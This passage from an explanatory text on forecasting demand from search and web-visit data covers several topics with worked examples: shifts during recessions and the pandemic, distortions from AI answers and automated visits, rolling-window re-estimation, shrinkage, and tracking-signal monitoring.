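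Recessions provide evidence that the usefulness of searches for forecasting changes, but not necessarily that their coefficient does. Searches improved Varian and Choi's forecasts of unemployment claims in the 2007–2009 recession but made them worse over the whole period. Searches may become more informative when people suddenly lose their jobs. Or past claims may become less informative at such times, which would make searches more useful even if their coefficient stayed the same. Hu and colleagues found more car searches when consumer confidence was low. If the extra searches came from hesitant buyers, each search would correspond to fewer sales in a recession than in a boom.

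What people search for can change quickly, as it did during the 2009 flu pandemic. In the updated Flu Trends model, searches for specific symptoms such as fever fell from 39% of the total before the pandemic to 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second. Searches for names of the illness rose from 3% to 11% in the first wave, then fell to 8% in the second.

COVID-19 probably changed the link between online activity and car sales even more, although this is an inference from how the market worked. When dealers closed their showrooms, people who would normally have visited them could only look at cars online, so visits per order should have risen. Later, a shortage of computer chips kept carmakers from building all the cars people wanted, which could have hidden the link between visits and demand.

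### AI answers, shopping assistants and automated visits

AI tools can affect searches and site visits differently. According to TÜV NORD, 13% of car buyers used an AI tool. That share is large enough to matter for the search index, but it doesn't show how many searches disappeared, because these buyers may have used Google as well.

If AI tools draw other kinds of searches away from Google, they could also raise the index for cars. Suppose 200 out of 1,000,000 Google searches are for a certain model. If 200,000 of the other searches, such as homework questions and recipes, move to chatbots, the model's share rises from 0.020% to 0.025%, and the index rises by 25% even though interest in the car hasn't changed.

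Automated searches from outside Google could inflate the index. Google says it filters out the vast majority but sometimes leaves a few in, because removing them would reveal to their senders that Google had detected them. This should make little difference for a popular brand, but for a variant with few searches, even a small number of automated queries could look like a surge of interest. Google's own AI tools shouldn't inflate the index, because Google excludes their internal searches.

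Visits to a carmaker's site can fall even when the number of searches stays the same. If an AI-written answer at the top of the results page includes a car's price and range, people have less reason to open the maker's site. For example, 10,000 searches might lead to 3,000 site visits and 100 orders. If AI answers reduce the visits to 2,000 while searches and orders stay the same, a forecast that assumes 30 visits per order predicts only 67 orders, while one that assumes 100 searches per order still predicts 100.

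A shopping assistant can instead add visits by checking ten makers' sites for one customer. If 1,000 automated visits happened to replace the 1,000 lost human ones, the total would return to 3,000 and the forecast to 100. An assistant that fills in a configurator could also leave thousands of specifications based on default settings, which would distort a forecast of demand for particular colours or engines.

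These effects on accuracy are inferred from how the tools work, not measured from forecast errors. If the people who still visit a carmaker's site are mostly serious buyers, visits could instead become a better signal once the forecaster has re-estimated the ratio. A carmaker can prepare by separately recording visits it identifies as automated and by regularly asking buyers whether they used a search engine, the configurator or an AI assistant.

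### Re-estimating on recent data

The most common safeguard is to estimate the model only on recent data, but estimates from a short period are noisy. Suppose a carmaker gets 10,000 configurator visits a month, and every 100 visits have always led to an average of two orders, or 200 a month. Then buyers change, and 100 visits lead to only 1.5 orders, or 150 a month. Because of random variation, the ratio calculated from a single month has a standard deviation of 0.4 orders per 100 visits.

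The carmaker forecasts orders by averaging the monthly ratios over the latest 6 or 24 months. The random error in the average is 0.4 ÷ √6 = 0.16 over 6 months and 0.4 ÷ √24 = 0.08 over 24 months, or about 16 and 8 orders. Six months after the change, the 6-month window contains only new data. The 24-month window still contains 18 old months, so its average is (18 × 2 + 6 × 1.5) ÷ 24 = 1.875 instead of 1.5, and the forecast is 38 orders too high. The table combines the random error and the error from old data into a typical miss.

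| Time | True average orders | Typical miss, 6-month window | Typical miss, 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 months after | 150 | 30 | 45 |
| 6 months after | 150 | 16 | 38 |
| 12 months after | 150 | 16 | 26 |
| 18 months after | 150 | 16 | 15 |
| 24 months after | 150 | 16 | 8 |

The short window is better for well over a year after buyers change their habits and worse the rest of the time. The carmaker should therefore use the long window if such changes come once a decade and the short one if they come every year.

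The best window also differs between products. In the 78-game test by Schaer and colleagues, the search model did better with a 52-week window than with a 20-week one. For daily views of corporate videos, extending the window from 20 to 52 days raised the relative error of the model that used Facebook shares from 1.184 to 1.289. Interest in a viral video can disappear within weeks, so older data may make the forecasts worse. Part of the difference could also come from the later start of the test, as with the games.

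### Letting the coefficient move

Instead of dropping old months all at once, a forecaster can let the coefficient change a little each month. A simple version works like exponential smoothing:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (this month's ratio − old estimate)

With g = 0.2, a new ratio of 1.5 lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.9. If the ratio stays at 1.5, the estimate falls to about 1.63 after six months. In normal times its random error is about 13 orders, which is between the errors of the two windows.

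The drawback is that someone has to choose g. A high value makes the coefficients respond to noise, while a low value makes them slow to adjust to real changes. More elaborate models use the data to estimate how quickly the coefficients should adjust, but they need a long history, which a product that has been on sale for two years doesn't have. With several online variables, the model also has to identify which coefficient has changed, and a few bad months rarely contain enough information for that.

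### Giving the signal less weight

Shrinkage reduces coefficients towards zero, as the lasso and ARGO's penalty do. If the dealer group cuts its search coefficient from 0.5 to 0.25, a false jump of 30 index points adds 7.5 orders to the forecast instead of 15. But a real surge that should add 15 orders also adds 7.5. A company with many products can instead shrink each coefficient towards the average for similar products, which protects against noise without assuming that searches are useless. This works badly for an unusual product such as the redesigned Mercedes A-Class, which attracted many curious searchers, unlike the cars before it.

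Combining the search-based forecast with one from sales alone has a similar effect. If the false jump raises the group's ARX forecast from 110 to 125 and the sales-only forecast is 95, their average rises from 102.5 to 110. Averaging halves the effect of a jump, whether it is false or real, but has the advantage of also offsetting other mistakes in the ARX model. The group could give more weight to whichever forecast has recently been more accurate, but with only a few months of errors, the weights would depend largely on luck.

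### Watching the errors and the data

All these methods work better if someone notices when a relationship stops holding. A common check is the tracking signal, which divides the sum of recent errors by their average size. Suppose the last six forecasts were too high by 12, 18, 15, 9, 20 and 16 orders. The errors add up to 90 and their average size is 15, so the signal is 6, the highest possible value for six forecasts. If half the forecasts had been too high and half too low by similar amounts, the signal would be close to zero. Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, so it would have failed this check very early.

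A run of forecast errors in the same direction can be a false alarm. Even with a good model, six forecasts in a row miss in the same direction about 3% of the time if the errors are independent. A manufacturer that monitors 400 product lines would have about 12 such runs at any time, and more with forecasts six months ahead, whose errors tend to be similar from one month to the next. If it dropped the online data after every alarm, it would often discard a useful signal.

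Forecast errors also take time to show up. If buyers change their behaviour in January, the first faulty six-month forecast only proves wrong in July, and six misses in a row take until December. The company can get an earlier warning by checking its data each month for changes in the share of zeros in its search series, site visits per search, the share of automated visits and test drives per completed configuration. If visits per search fall by a third in January while test drives hold steady, the forecaster has reason to question the visit-based forecast six months before it can be compared with actual sales.
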